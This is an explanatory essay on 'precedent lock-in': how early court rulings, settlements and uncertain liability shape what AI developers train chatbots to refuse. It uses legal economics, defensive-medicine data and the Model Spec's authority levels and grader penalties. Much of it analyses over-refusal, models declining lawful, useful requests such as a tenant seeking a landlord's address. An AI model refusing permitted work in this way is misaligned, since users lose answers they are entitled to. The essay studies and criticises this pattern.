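# Legal precedent lock-in: how unsettled law and early court rulings shape what AI models are trained to refuse

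## Precedent, liability and refusal: the background

AI developers decide what their chatbots will refuse to do. Some refusals, such as declining to help make nerve agents, have little to do with the courts. Others follow the law, or a guess about where the law will end up. A chatbot that declines to print the lyrics of a pop song, or to say whether a named person has a criminal record, may do so because its developer fears a lawsuit. Courts have barely begun to decide when a developer is liable for what its model writes, so developers have to choose some behaviour in the meantime. Precedent lock-in occurs when that behaviour stays in place after the legal reason for it has weakened, or even though no court ever confirmed the reason.

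### Liability, with and without fault

Civil liability is a legal obligation to remedy a harm, usually by paying the injured person money (damages) and sometimes by obeying a court order to stop doing something (an injunction). Unlike criminal liability, it does not carry a prison sentence, and the person suing normally has to show only that their account is more likely true than not.

Most civil liability depends on fault, so the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent (careless) or worse. In United States defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, a private person can often win by proving negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a claimant suing a company must trace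 that state of mind to the particular people responsible for the publication. This is difficult with a chatbot, because no employee reads the sentence before the user does. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), written by two practising lawyers, predicts that courts will ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or maintaining the model, or in leaving a false output uncorrected after a complaint.

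Strict liability does not require proof of fault. The usual case involves a defective product. For example, a buyer hurt by an exploding kettle must show that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Fault can still matter to some extent, because US courts judging a product's design often ask whether a safer design was feasible. Whether a chatbot's words can be a defective product is unsettled. This matters to a developer because a record of careful testing is a good defense against a negligence claim but a much weaker one against a strict liability claim.

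### Which decisions bind which courts

A precedent is a court decision that later courts must or may follow. In common-law countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, a higher court's ruling binds the courts beneath it in the same system. Any other ruling is at most persuasive, which means that a judge may adopt its reasoning but doesn't have to. Cases start in a court of first instance, which hears the evidence. Appeal courts then review the results, mainly for mistakes of law, and make most binding precedent. A first-instance ruling generally binds the parties but no other judge.

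The United States has a federal court system and a separate one for each state, so even a widely reported ruling may bind almost no other courts. When Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over false statements by its chatbots, the company relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 decision by a Georgia trial court in the AI company's favour. Judge Adams was free to ignore that decision, but she read it closely and found it of little help. As Google presented it, one part of the Georgia test was whether the reader had actually believed the statement, which Delaware law does not require. The rest depended on evidence that nobody had yet gathered in Starbuck's case.

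Civil-law countries, including Germany and most of continental Europe, base their law on legislated codes. Judges apply the code, and earlier decisions generally do not formally bind later courts, though lower courts seldom depart from a settled line of rulings by the highest courts. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich, a first-instance court, treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop spreading false claims about two publishers. Techdirt called the ruling ground-breaking. Google had to obey it at once because it was a temporary injunction, but other German judges could still take a different view.

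According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, following precedent lets people predict the consequences of what they do, but judges lose some of their capacity to adjust to new conditions. The essay adds that precedent arguably also makes judges worse at noticing change, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the outcome.

### What each outcome settles

Headlines that an AI company "lost" in court often refer to a denied motion to dismiss. A defendant files this motion at the start of a case, arguing that the claim would fail even if every allegation were true. The judge therefore assumes that the allegations are true, and denying the motion means only that the case continues.

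Starbuck's case shows how little a plaintiff may need to survive a motion to dismiss. He listed 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions. To show that other people had seen such statements, he relied partly on the chatbot's own output, which said it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that this figure was also a fabrication, and that Starbuck could not reasonably ask the court to believe it while suing over the others. Adams allowed him to rely on it because Delaware's test at this stage is whether success is possible, not probable. Federal courts apply a somewhat stricter test, which requires a claim to be plausible. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question, which is the one that most interests other developers.

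A defendant who loses such a motion usually cannot appeal until the whole case is over, so a trial judge's provisional view can stand for years. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta tried to appeal early against rulings that had only partly accepted its defence under Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for their users' posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, dismissed the appeal. It held that the statute gives a defence to liability but no right to avoid being sued, so review can wait until after final judgment. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge had already refused one such request from Meta in the same litigation. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf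 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services much poorer than Meta will now have to pay to defend suits that the statute would eventually defeat. Her organisation campaigns for a broad reading of Section 230, but the point about cost holds whatever one thinks of the statute, because defendants must pay lawyers for as long as the case lasts.

Summary judgment comes later, after discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge decides the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. *Walters* ended this way. By then the Georgia court knew which warnings the user had seen, and the plaintiff had produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Such a decision is a much better guide to the law than a refused motion,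 because the judge has applied the rules to evidence, but it is still the decision of one trial court.

A jury's verdict decides who wins a case, subject to challenge, but juries don't give reasons that later courts could follow. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported. Lawyers on both sides will still use the verdict to guess what the next jury might do. The Crowell & Moring article also reports that in April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a similar suit. That suit had not reached trial, but every lower court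 in the state must now follow the ruling.

A settlement creates no precedent, because no judge rules on who was right, and its terms are usually confidential. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, six months before he sued Google, because Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in AI, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports only that he later dropped the case. A company may change its product after a settlement, but the change is not evidence of what a court would have required. By December 2025, most American suits over false chatbot statements had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling, according to Bloomberg Government.

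### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is why American internet companies rarely pay damages for what their users write. Under it, no provider of an online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed on Facebook can sue the author of the post but generally cannot sue Facebook. The protection ends where the service helped to create or develop the content, and many courts decide this by asking whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website. The site was immune for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools it had designed to sort people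 by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The statute also has an exception for intellectual property, so it does not protect services from copyright claims.

Most commentators doubt that Section 230 covers text that a model writes itself. Unlike a search engine, which shows extracts from other people's pages, a language model composes new sentences, which may be false even when every source it draws on is true. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, conclude that the statute will not protect a developer for such new content, though they describe a spectrum on which a system that only quotes existing pages, much like a search engine, has a far better claim to protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark about AI-written poetry and polemics during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute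 as a congressman, takes the same view (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026). Some defendants seem to agree. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) pointed out that Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, had not raised Section 230 in the suit against it.

There are also arguments for applying Section 230 to AI-generated content. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input", meaning the user's prompt and the public text it learned from, and the Congressional Research Service thought that courts might accept an analogy with search engines or autocomplete. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) asked Congress to extend the statute to AI-generated content, which suggests that the current wording might not cover it. The question was still open in August 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the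 Posts* said lower courts had reached varying conclusions.

Henderson observes in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that the more a developer shapes a model's speech to its own preferences, the weaker its claim to be passing on other people's words. Training a model to refuse is one way of shaping its speech, so Section 230 could, in principle, reward a developer for doing less to make its model safe. This incentive disappears if the statute does not cover model-written text, which remains in doubt.

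### What counts as a refusal

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a user asks. In the familiar form, it politely turns down the whole request, perhaps with a reply that opens "As a language model". A partial or hedged answer is harder to spot. The model gives general information but leaves out the detail the user wanted, or surrounds the answer with warnings. Henderson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer worried about defamation tunes its model to write only positive things about people, because that is technically easier than making it accurate. A user who asked about a cruel historical figure would get a fluent but misleading answer, with no sign that anything was missing.

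When an output is blocked, the model answers the request instead of declining it, but separate software called an output filter withholds the text or cuts it off partway. Withdrawing a feature goes further. A company that closes open-ended chat to users under eighteen, for example, has refused all of their requests in advance. These differences affect how easily a company can reverse a decision. An engineer can delete a filter's rule in an afternoon, while undoing a trained habit generally requires more training.

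Over-refusal means refusing a request that is lawful and harmless to answer. It need not have a legal cause. Developers also try to train models to decline when they are likely to be wrong, and a model may refuse to discuss an obscure person's past for this reason. To an outside observer, this refusal looks the same as one trained into the model to avoid libel suits.

### Precedent lock-in

Precedent lock-in takes three steps. First, an early legal event occurs, such as a ruling, a settlement or a credible threat to sue. Second, a developer responds by changing what its model will do. Third, the changed behaviour persists after the legal reason for it has weakened, or even though no court ever confirmed that reason. All three steps are necessary, so a refusal that a binding precedent still requires counts as compliance rather than lock-in. The term also excludes refusals that the developer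 would have adopted anyway, for safety or for its reputation, because no legal event caused them.

People who had lost money in a stock scam sued Meta, alleging that its AI tools had helped write the fraudulent advertisements. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230 because the AI-written wording was "still the creation of Meta". In June the same judge dismissed it because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, this was a securities case and federal law barred the plaintiffs' claims. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, predicted that the June ruling would attract less attention than the March one. About seven weeks later Crowell & Moring cited the March ruling to clients without mentioning that the case was over, and advised platforms to avoid having AI generate new or edited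 content from users' posts.

The firm was entitled to cite the ruling because the June decision left its reasoning on Section 230 unchanged. But that reasoning comes from one trial judge at the earliest stage of a case that has since failed, and an appeal court may never review it. Nothing public shows that Meta or any other company changed a model because of the ruling or the advice.

That gap is common, partly because the subject is not an established field, and "precedent lock-in" is not an established term. Legal scholars have studied how early decisions steer later courts, but not how they affect software. Computer scientists count refusals but seldom know the reasons for them. Developers do know, and the reasons they sometimes publish are the best available evidence linking a lawsuit to a model's behaviour, though a company has its own motives in choosing which reasons to give. Timing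 is weaker evidence, because developers revise their models every few months for many purposes, so some change will follow almost any ruling. Without a published reason or suggestive timing, researchers can only infer a legal motive from what a cautious company would probably do.

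## Why uncertain liability can produce too much caution or too little

To infer a legal motive from what a cautious company would probably do, researchers need some account of how companies behave when the law is unclear. Economists who have modelled the problem find that the same actor may be too careful or too careless, depending on how unclear the law is and on who gains from the risky activity. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) quotes the more intuitive view, which the US Supreme Court took in 1972, that unclear rules lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would.

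### The basic model

Much of the later work starts from a model that Calfee and Craswell developed at the US Federal Trade Commission and presented in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). In the model, an actor chooses how much risk to take, written *x*. A higher *x* means less care. For a railway, that might mean spending less on catching sparks, and for a chatbot developer, it could mean letting the chatbot answer more borderline questions.

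An actor that takes a level of risk *x* gains B(*x*) and causes other people expected harm of L(*x*). Each extra unit of risk adds less benefit and more harm than the one before, so the best level for society, *x*\*, is where the added benefit equals the added harm. A court will later decide the highest level of risk that the law allowed. If the actor knew in advance that the court would pick *x*\*, it would choose exactly *x*\*. An actor within the limit pays no damages, so taking less risk would only give up benefits, while taking more would mean paying for all the harm.

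Now suppose that the actor knows only the range of limits that a court might pick. F(*x*) is the probability that the limit turns out to be lower than *x*, which would make the actor liable. This probability falls as the actor takes more care. The actor's expected profit is its benefit minus the damages it can expect to pay:

P(*x*) = B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*)

To find out whether the actor will stop at the best level, Calfee and Craswell calculate how profit changes if it goes slightly beyond *x*\*. With a prime marking a rate of change, the answer is:

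[1 − F(*x*\*)]L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*)L(*x*\*)

The part before the minus sign encourages carelessness, because the actor keeps the whole benefit of the extra risk but may not have to pay for the extra harm. The part after it encourages caution, because extra risk also raises the chance of having to pay for everything, including harm that would have happened anyway. The actor takes too much risk if the total is positive and too little if it is negative.

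*Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) gives the example of a driver who should slow down because doing so costs $4 in lost time and reduces the expected harm to others by $6. But if there is only a 50% chance that a court will impose liability, slowing down reduces the driver's expected damages by only $3, so the driver doesn't slow down. The driver can also be too cautious if slowing down makes liability less likely. Suppose it reduces expected harm from $106 to $100 and cuts the chance of liability from 50% to 45%. The driver's expected damages then fall by $8, from $53 to $45, so the driver would spend $7 on a precaution that prevents only $6 of harm.

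### How unclear the law has to be

In a 1986 article, Craswell and Calfee put numbers into the formula. They assumed that the limits a court might set form a bell curve centred on the best level, so the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. The standard deviation measures how widely those limits are spread. Raskolnikov reproduces one of their simulations, in which the best level of risk is 500, and adds the actor's chance of avoiding liability.

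| Standard deviation of the possible limits | Risk the actor chooses (best level: 500) | Chance of avoiding liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | about 100% |
| 50 | 425 | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 529 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

A little uncertainty makes the actor more careful, because a small sacrifice greatly reduces the chance of liability. At a standard deviation of 100, the actor takes almost a fifth less risk than would be best. As the law gets vaguer, the same sacrifice reduces the chance of liability by less, so the actor starts to take more risk again. If expected harm rises in proportion to *x*, the two effects cancel out when the standard deviation is about 80% of the best level of *x* (400 in the table). Above that point, the actor takes too much risk.

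The last two rows may be unrealistic. With a spread of 500, the bell curve implies that an actor who took no risk would still have a 16% chance of being liable, and with a spread of 1,000, a 31% chance. Raskolnikov thinks a bell curve this wide is an implausible model of legal uncertainty, because lawyers can nearly always name some conduct that is certainly safe. Schwartz also concludes that uncertainty generally leads to excessive care unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal.

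A laboratory experiment in *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) found both effects. People chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the permitted limit would fall. They chose too little activity only when the limit varied slightly, and too much when it became less predictable. Even minimal variation made individual choices erratic. The participants chose on a sliding scale that showed the payoffs, which is very different from a company taking legal advice, and Raskolnikov objects that some of the experiment's distributions were too wide to be realistic.

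In the table, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 100 makes the actor more restrained but lowers its chance of avoiding liability from nearly 100% to 82%. Similarly, an AI developer facing vague law could refuse more requests than one facing clear law and still be more likely to lose in court. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's outputs are legally safe.

### What a liable actor has to pay for

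The pull towards excess care depends on the assumption that a liable actor pays for all the harm that occurs, not only the harm its violation added. Two other legal scholars, Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, rejected that assumption. Schwartz explains Kahan's objection with a cricket ground. Suppose the best fence is ten feet high, but every court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than it saves in damages, since ten feet is the best height. The owner therefore builds the ten-foot fence. Calfee and Craswell's algebra gives the same result. When a liable actor pays only for the harm its violation added, the term that encourages extra caution drops out of the formula, and uncertainty can only make the actor less careful.

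Schwartz suspects that courts follow Kahan's rule when it is easy to tell which harm proper care would have prevented, and hold defendants liable for all the harm when it isn't. Chatbot cases are probably the second kind. A chatbot's output varies from one run to the next, so it would be difficult to prove that a better-tested model would have avoided a particular false sentence. If courts then held developers liable for all the harm, developers would again have an incentive to take too much care.

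Calfee and Craswell also assume at first that the actor cares only about average gains and losses. In an appendix, they show that an actor who especially dislikes large losses will be more cautious. A start-up that could not survive one large damages award might therefore refuse requests that a richer company would accept with the same odds of liability.

### The one-dollar answer

In the basic model, the actor receives the whole benefit of taking a risk, but a chatbot developer usually receives only part of it, as the following invented example shows.

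Suppose an answer is worth $1 to the user and $0.05 to the developer. It carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 claim, so its expected legal cost is $0.50. The developer would lose $0.45 on average by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. But if the claim matches the real harm, the answer is worth giving, because it creates $1.05 of combined benefit for $0.50 of expected harm.

The developer will answer only if the chance of a claim is below 1 in 1,000,000, but society gains from the answer as long as the chance is below about 1 in 48,000. The developer therefore refuses every request between those two figures, although each is worth answering, even if it knows the odds exactly. Uncertainty about the law makes this worse by adding a chance of a claim to lawful answers. For example, the $50,000 might be the cost of defending a suit that the developer would eventually win. Refusing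 would then save legal fees but prevent no unlawful harm.

Collateral censorship occurs when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it would bear the liability but gains little from the speech. The usual example is a website that deletes a user's post after a complaint. The post may matter a great deal to its author, but it is one of millions to the website. In the United States, Section 230 reduces this incentive by removing most of the website's liability. A chatbot's answer isn't quite the same, since the developer's own system writes the words. But the developer would similarly bear the liability and gain little from any one answer, and the user who wanted the answer has no say in whether the chatbot refuses.

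The result changes if the developer gains more from answering. It could charge extra for risky questions, although a flat monthly subscription makes that difficult. Competition can also make answering more valuable. If one refusal in forty led a user to cancel a subscription worth $20 to the developer, each refusal would cost $0.50 on average, and the developer would do slightly better by answering. Over-refusal should therefore be most common where users are unlikely to leave over it, perhaps because the question is rare or because rival chatbots refuse it too.

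### When uncertainty is harmless or useful

Whether uncertainty hurts a company depends on what the company is uncertain about. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, model a firm that cares only about average outcomes. They find that the firm loses from vague rules or disputed facts when enforcers concentrate on the worst violations. Greater vagueness makes the firm's conduct more likely to look like a serious violation, which attracts a penalty, and also more likely to look easily compliant, which earns no reward. This may be why three-quarters of 2,580 businesses in a survey Raskolnikov cites would support paying more tax in return for clearer guidance on tax planning.

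By contrast, uncertainty about the size of the penalty does not affect such a firm if the average stays the same. In the one-dollar example, the developer's expected cost is $0.50 whether the award is sure to be $50,000 or equally likely to be $100,000 or nothing. Baker and Raskolnikov reach the same result for uncertainty about detection, as long as it does not depend on how careful the firm was. This suggests that unpredictable jury awards matter less to a large developer than not knowing which answers are unlawful, though a small company could reasonably fear both.

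Their firm gains from vague law when it needs advance permission from a cautious regulator. The regulator approves only proposals that comfortably meet the standard, and vagueness raises the chance that the regulator will read the standard as lenient. Courts don't approve chatbot answers in advance, so this result has little bearing on refusals.

While Baker and Raskolnikov consider what is good for the firm, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, consider what is good for society, and argue that vague standards can help when some people can take care more easily than others. Under a clear standard, many people do exactly what it requires, even those who could easily do more. If they are unsure what the standard requires, a little more care always reduces their expected damages, so those who can take care more easily take more of it. People also judge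 what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, which leads more capable people to assume that the law expects more. By this reasoning, a large AI company with good filters might take more precautions than a small one, even if courts didn't set separate standards for them. That benefit would shrink if developers copied one another's policies.

### Pressures towards too little caution

Many injured people never sue. As Schwartz explains, a victim will sue only if the expected award exceeds the cost of suing, so an injurer can ignore some of the harm it causes. If a false statement does $5,000 of damage and a lawsuit costs $20,000, the person it describes probably won't sue. A chatbot that made such statements about thousands of people could cause a lot of harm at little legal cost to its developer.

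The same reasoning can also favour refusal. Omission harm, the harm from what a model leaves out, rarely produces a plausible claimant. Someone who needed a frank answer about a medicine and got a vague one would struggle to prove what the frank answer would have changed. The developer can therefore ignore most of the harm from refusing, as well as the harm from false statements about people who can't afford lawyers. It has much more reason to worry about a false statement about someone with money and a reputation to defend.

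Disclaimers weaken the link between avoiding harm and avoiding liability. The evidence in *Walters*, which OpenAI won, included warnings that the user had seen. If a warning cut the chance of a claim in the one-dollar example by 90%, the developer's expected cost would fall from $0.50 to $0.05, and it could break even by answering. Some readers would benefit because they would heed the warning and check the answer. But the model would be just as likely to write something false, and the developer would have less reason to spend money on accuracy.

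A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $10 million in assets and a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A precaution that removed this risk would be worth $10 million to society but only $100,000 to the developer, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to $10 million. The developer would therefore not spend $1 million on the precaution. A start-up may be too cautious about lawsuits it could afford to lose and not cautious enough about a disaster that would bankrupt it.

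Some decisions, such as whether to install a particular safeguard, are closer to a yes-or-no choice than a matter of degree. Schwartz describes a separate group of models for these choices, in which every type of court error reduces compliance. When courts punish companies that took care, or excuse companies that did not, the advantage of taking care shrinks.

Legal advice can also reduce caution over time. Raskolnikov argues that clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper and less careful interpretations of a vague rule, and that the accepted interpretation gradually loosens unless the government intervenes. His examples come mainly from tax, where the client keeps the money it saves. Doctrinal feedback would instead tighten the standard, as courts come to treat cautious private practice as evidence of what the law requires.

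### Evidence from doctors and web hosts

The best-studied case of caution under uncertain liability is defensive medicine, in which doctors make treatment decisions mainly to avoid lawsuits. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and emergency medicine. According to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, 824 doctors replied (65%), and 93% of them reported practising defensive medicine. 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. A chatbot's unnecessary warnings are similar to the extra tests, and its refusals are similar to avoiding patients.

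The 93% figure shows how common the practice was among these doctors, but not how much care it changed. The doctors worked in risky specialties and were describing their own motives at a time when malpractice insurance was unusually unstable. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a review of 27 studies covering 14,603 doctors, found rates of defensive medicine from 6.7% among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands to 99.8% among general practitioners in Iran. This range probably reflects differences in the questions asked as well as in the law.

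Doctors' fear of lawsuits doesn't closely follow their risk either. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* reports that 7.4% of American doctors faced a claim each year, and 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. The annual chance of a claim was 19.1% for neurosurgeons, 5.2% for family doctors and 2.6% for psychiatrists. Yet *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* describes a 2009 national survey in which doctors in lower-risk fields such as primary care were as worried about malpractice as those in high-risk ones. If doctors misjudge their exposure despite decades of claims data, AI developers could easily misjudge theirs with only a handful of rulings.

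A better test compares patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. The US military health system allows this comparison because active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment at military facilities, while any patient treated at a civilian facility can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used closures of military hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere, to separate the effect of liability from patients' own choices. They found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from suit reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This implies that the threat of lawsuits produces some wasteful care, but much less than one might expect from the 93% figure.

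Extra care may still protect the doctor from claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* describes research by Anupam Jena and colleagues, who found that higher-spending doctors faced fewer claims in six of seven specialties. Among internal medicine doctors, the fifth who spent least, at about $19,000 per hospital admission, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year. For the fifth who spent most, at about $39,000, the chance was 0.3%. The study adjusted for differences between patients but could not show that the spending itself prevented the claims. Even so, more care went with a lower chance of liability, which is the pattern required for excess caution in Calfee and Craswell's model. Doctors also rarely pay for the tests they order, just as a developer doesn't bear most of the harm from a refusal.

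Copyright takedowns are closer to the chatbot case. Under a 1998 US law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright complaint is generally protected from damages, while one that leaves it up may lose that protection. A mistaken removal does the website very little harm. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30% of requests were of questionable validity. Google did not necessarily grant all of these requests, so the figures don't measure mistaken removals.

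A small Dutch experiment tested how internet providers respond to a false copyright complaint. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, posted a text by Multatuli, a writer who died in 1887, with ten providers. The text was plainly out of copyright, and the page said so. Nas then complained to each provider from a free email account, claiming to represent a society that owned the rights. She had invented the society. Seven of the ten providers took the text down. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, but Nas knew that the text was lawful and that her complaint was the only reason to remove it.

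## How a legal risk becomes a trained refusal

A chatbot's refusal involves more steps than the decision each Dutch provider made, which was to read one complaint and keep or remove one page. The process can begin with a lawyer's worry, followed by a written rule, example conversations, automatic scoring and training. Outsiders can see only some of those steps.

For example, a tenant might give a chatbot a landlord's full name and ask for the landlord's home address to send a legal notice. In much of the United States, anyone can search public records of who owns a house, so answering may be lawful and useful. But a stalker could ask the same question, and European data protection law restricts what companies do with personal data, even data that are already public.

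### From legal advice to a written rule

The developer first has to estimate how likely a court is to hold it liable for giving out the address, and how much losing would cost. Developers generally keep these estimates private. Legal advice is confidential, and an opponent in a lawsuit can rarely force a company to hand it over.

The written rule that follows is easier to see, because some developers publish a behaviour specification that describes how their models should act. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that little independent guidance exists on how to write one. OpenAI's version is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the text and many more comment on it, including legal staff. Much of the drafting restates existing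 internal policies in simpler words. A lawyer's concern could therefore end up in the Spec as an ordinary rule, with nothing to show where it came from.

The October 2025 version of the Spec also lists three company aims: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). "License to operate" is business jargon for the tolerance of the public and the authorities. The third aim is good evidence that OpenAI considers its own legal exposure when it decides how its models should behave. But it doesn't connect any particular refusal with that exposure, and it groups legal harm with reputational harm, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI has since explained that the aims are not direct instructions to the model, although they should help to resolve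 ambiguities in the rules.

### Who can override a rule

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. In the Spec, "developers" are OpenAI's business customers, who build their own products on its models.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec | Nobody within a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages that it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
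| Developer | Business customers, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; customers can change the defaults |
| User | The person chatting, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and customers; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

The rules on obeying the law, respecting creators' rights and protecting privacy are at the Root level. The rule against erotica is at the System level, which OpenAI created partly to treat users differently by age. In the February 2025 version, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews, all four rules were at the same top level, called Platform. The new arrangement dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

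The privacy rule covers private information even if it is available somewhere online, so it probably covers the landlord's address. Because the rule is at Root, a property-management company that built a product on the model couldn't override it, even if its own lawyers had approved the answer and it offered to pay any claim. OpenAI also instructs the model to "default to inaction" when two Root rules conflict, which favours refusal. Below Root, OpenAI relies more on competition. It lets business customers restrict their own products as they like, expecting overly restrictive ones to lose users. Competition can't remove a Root rule unless business customers leave OpenAI altogether or threaten to.

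### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that the instructions don't address. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* reports that the company also dropped most of its rules on style and started calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

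In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and found that the levels of authority were fundamentally unchanged, but the explanation of what Root is for had changed. In 2025 OpenAI had emphasised catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the order of authority. It now puts more weight on exposing private personal information and violating applicable laws. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though most of the key elements appear in both versions. The change brings the stated purpose of Root closer to the things people sue over. That alone doesn't show a legal motive, because leaking someone's address can lead to physical harm as well as a lawsuit.

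None of the five values mentions OpenAI's own legal position. But the values govern the model's conduct, while the three aims describe the company's, so the new structure doesn't show whether OpenAI still words the third aim as it did in October 2025. In March 2026 the company gave that aim only as "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate", with no mention of legal or reputational harm. This is probably a summary rather than a retreat from the longer wording, because OpenAI used the same short form in February 2025, when it announced an earlier version of the Spec.

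### Examples, graders and the refusal threshold

A rule has no effect on a model until the developer trains the model to follow it. The Spec contains short example conversations, usually with one good reply and one bad one, meant to show where a difficult boundary lies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The tenant's request is a hard case, and examples of only a stalker asking for an address and a journalist asking for a press office's telephone number would not teach a model how to answer it.

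The published examples are a small selection, and OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves out many internal policy distinctions and much of its training process. During training, a grader, usually another AI model, scores large numbers of replies against the policy. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

How readily the model refuses depends on how the scoring treats two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an answer would violate the policy. If c_v is the penalty for a violation and c_r the penalty for a needless refusal, answering has an expected penalty of p × c_v. Refusing has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × c_r, because the refusal is needless whenever the answer would have been acceptable. The model does better by refusing when:

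p × c_v > (1 − p) × c_r

which rearranges to:

p > c_r / (c_r + c_v)

| Penalty for a violation (a needless refusal costs 1) | The model should refuse when the chance of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a violation and 1 for a needless refusal, and 100 people make requests like the tenant's, each with a 10% chance of being a violation. Answering them all would produce about 10 violations, for a total penalty of about 100. Refusing them all would produce about 90 needless refusals, for a total of about 90. The model would learn to refuse all 100, so about 90 people with acceptable requests would go without an answer even though the training worked as designed. If the developer doubled the penalty for a needless refusal, the total for refusing would rise to about 180 and the model would learn to answer. OpenAI doesn't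 publish penalties of this kind, so outsiders can't calculate its real threshold, and trained models only approximate the best policy.

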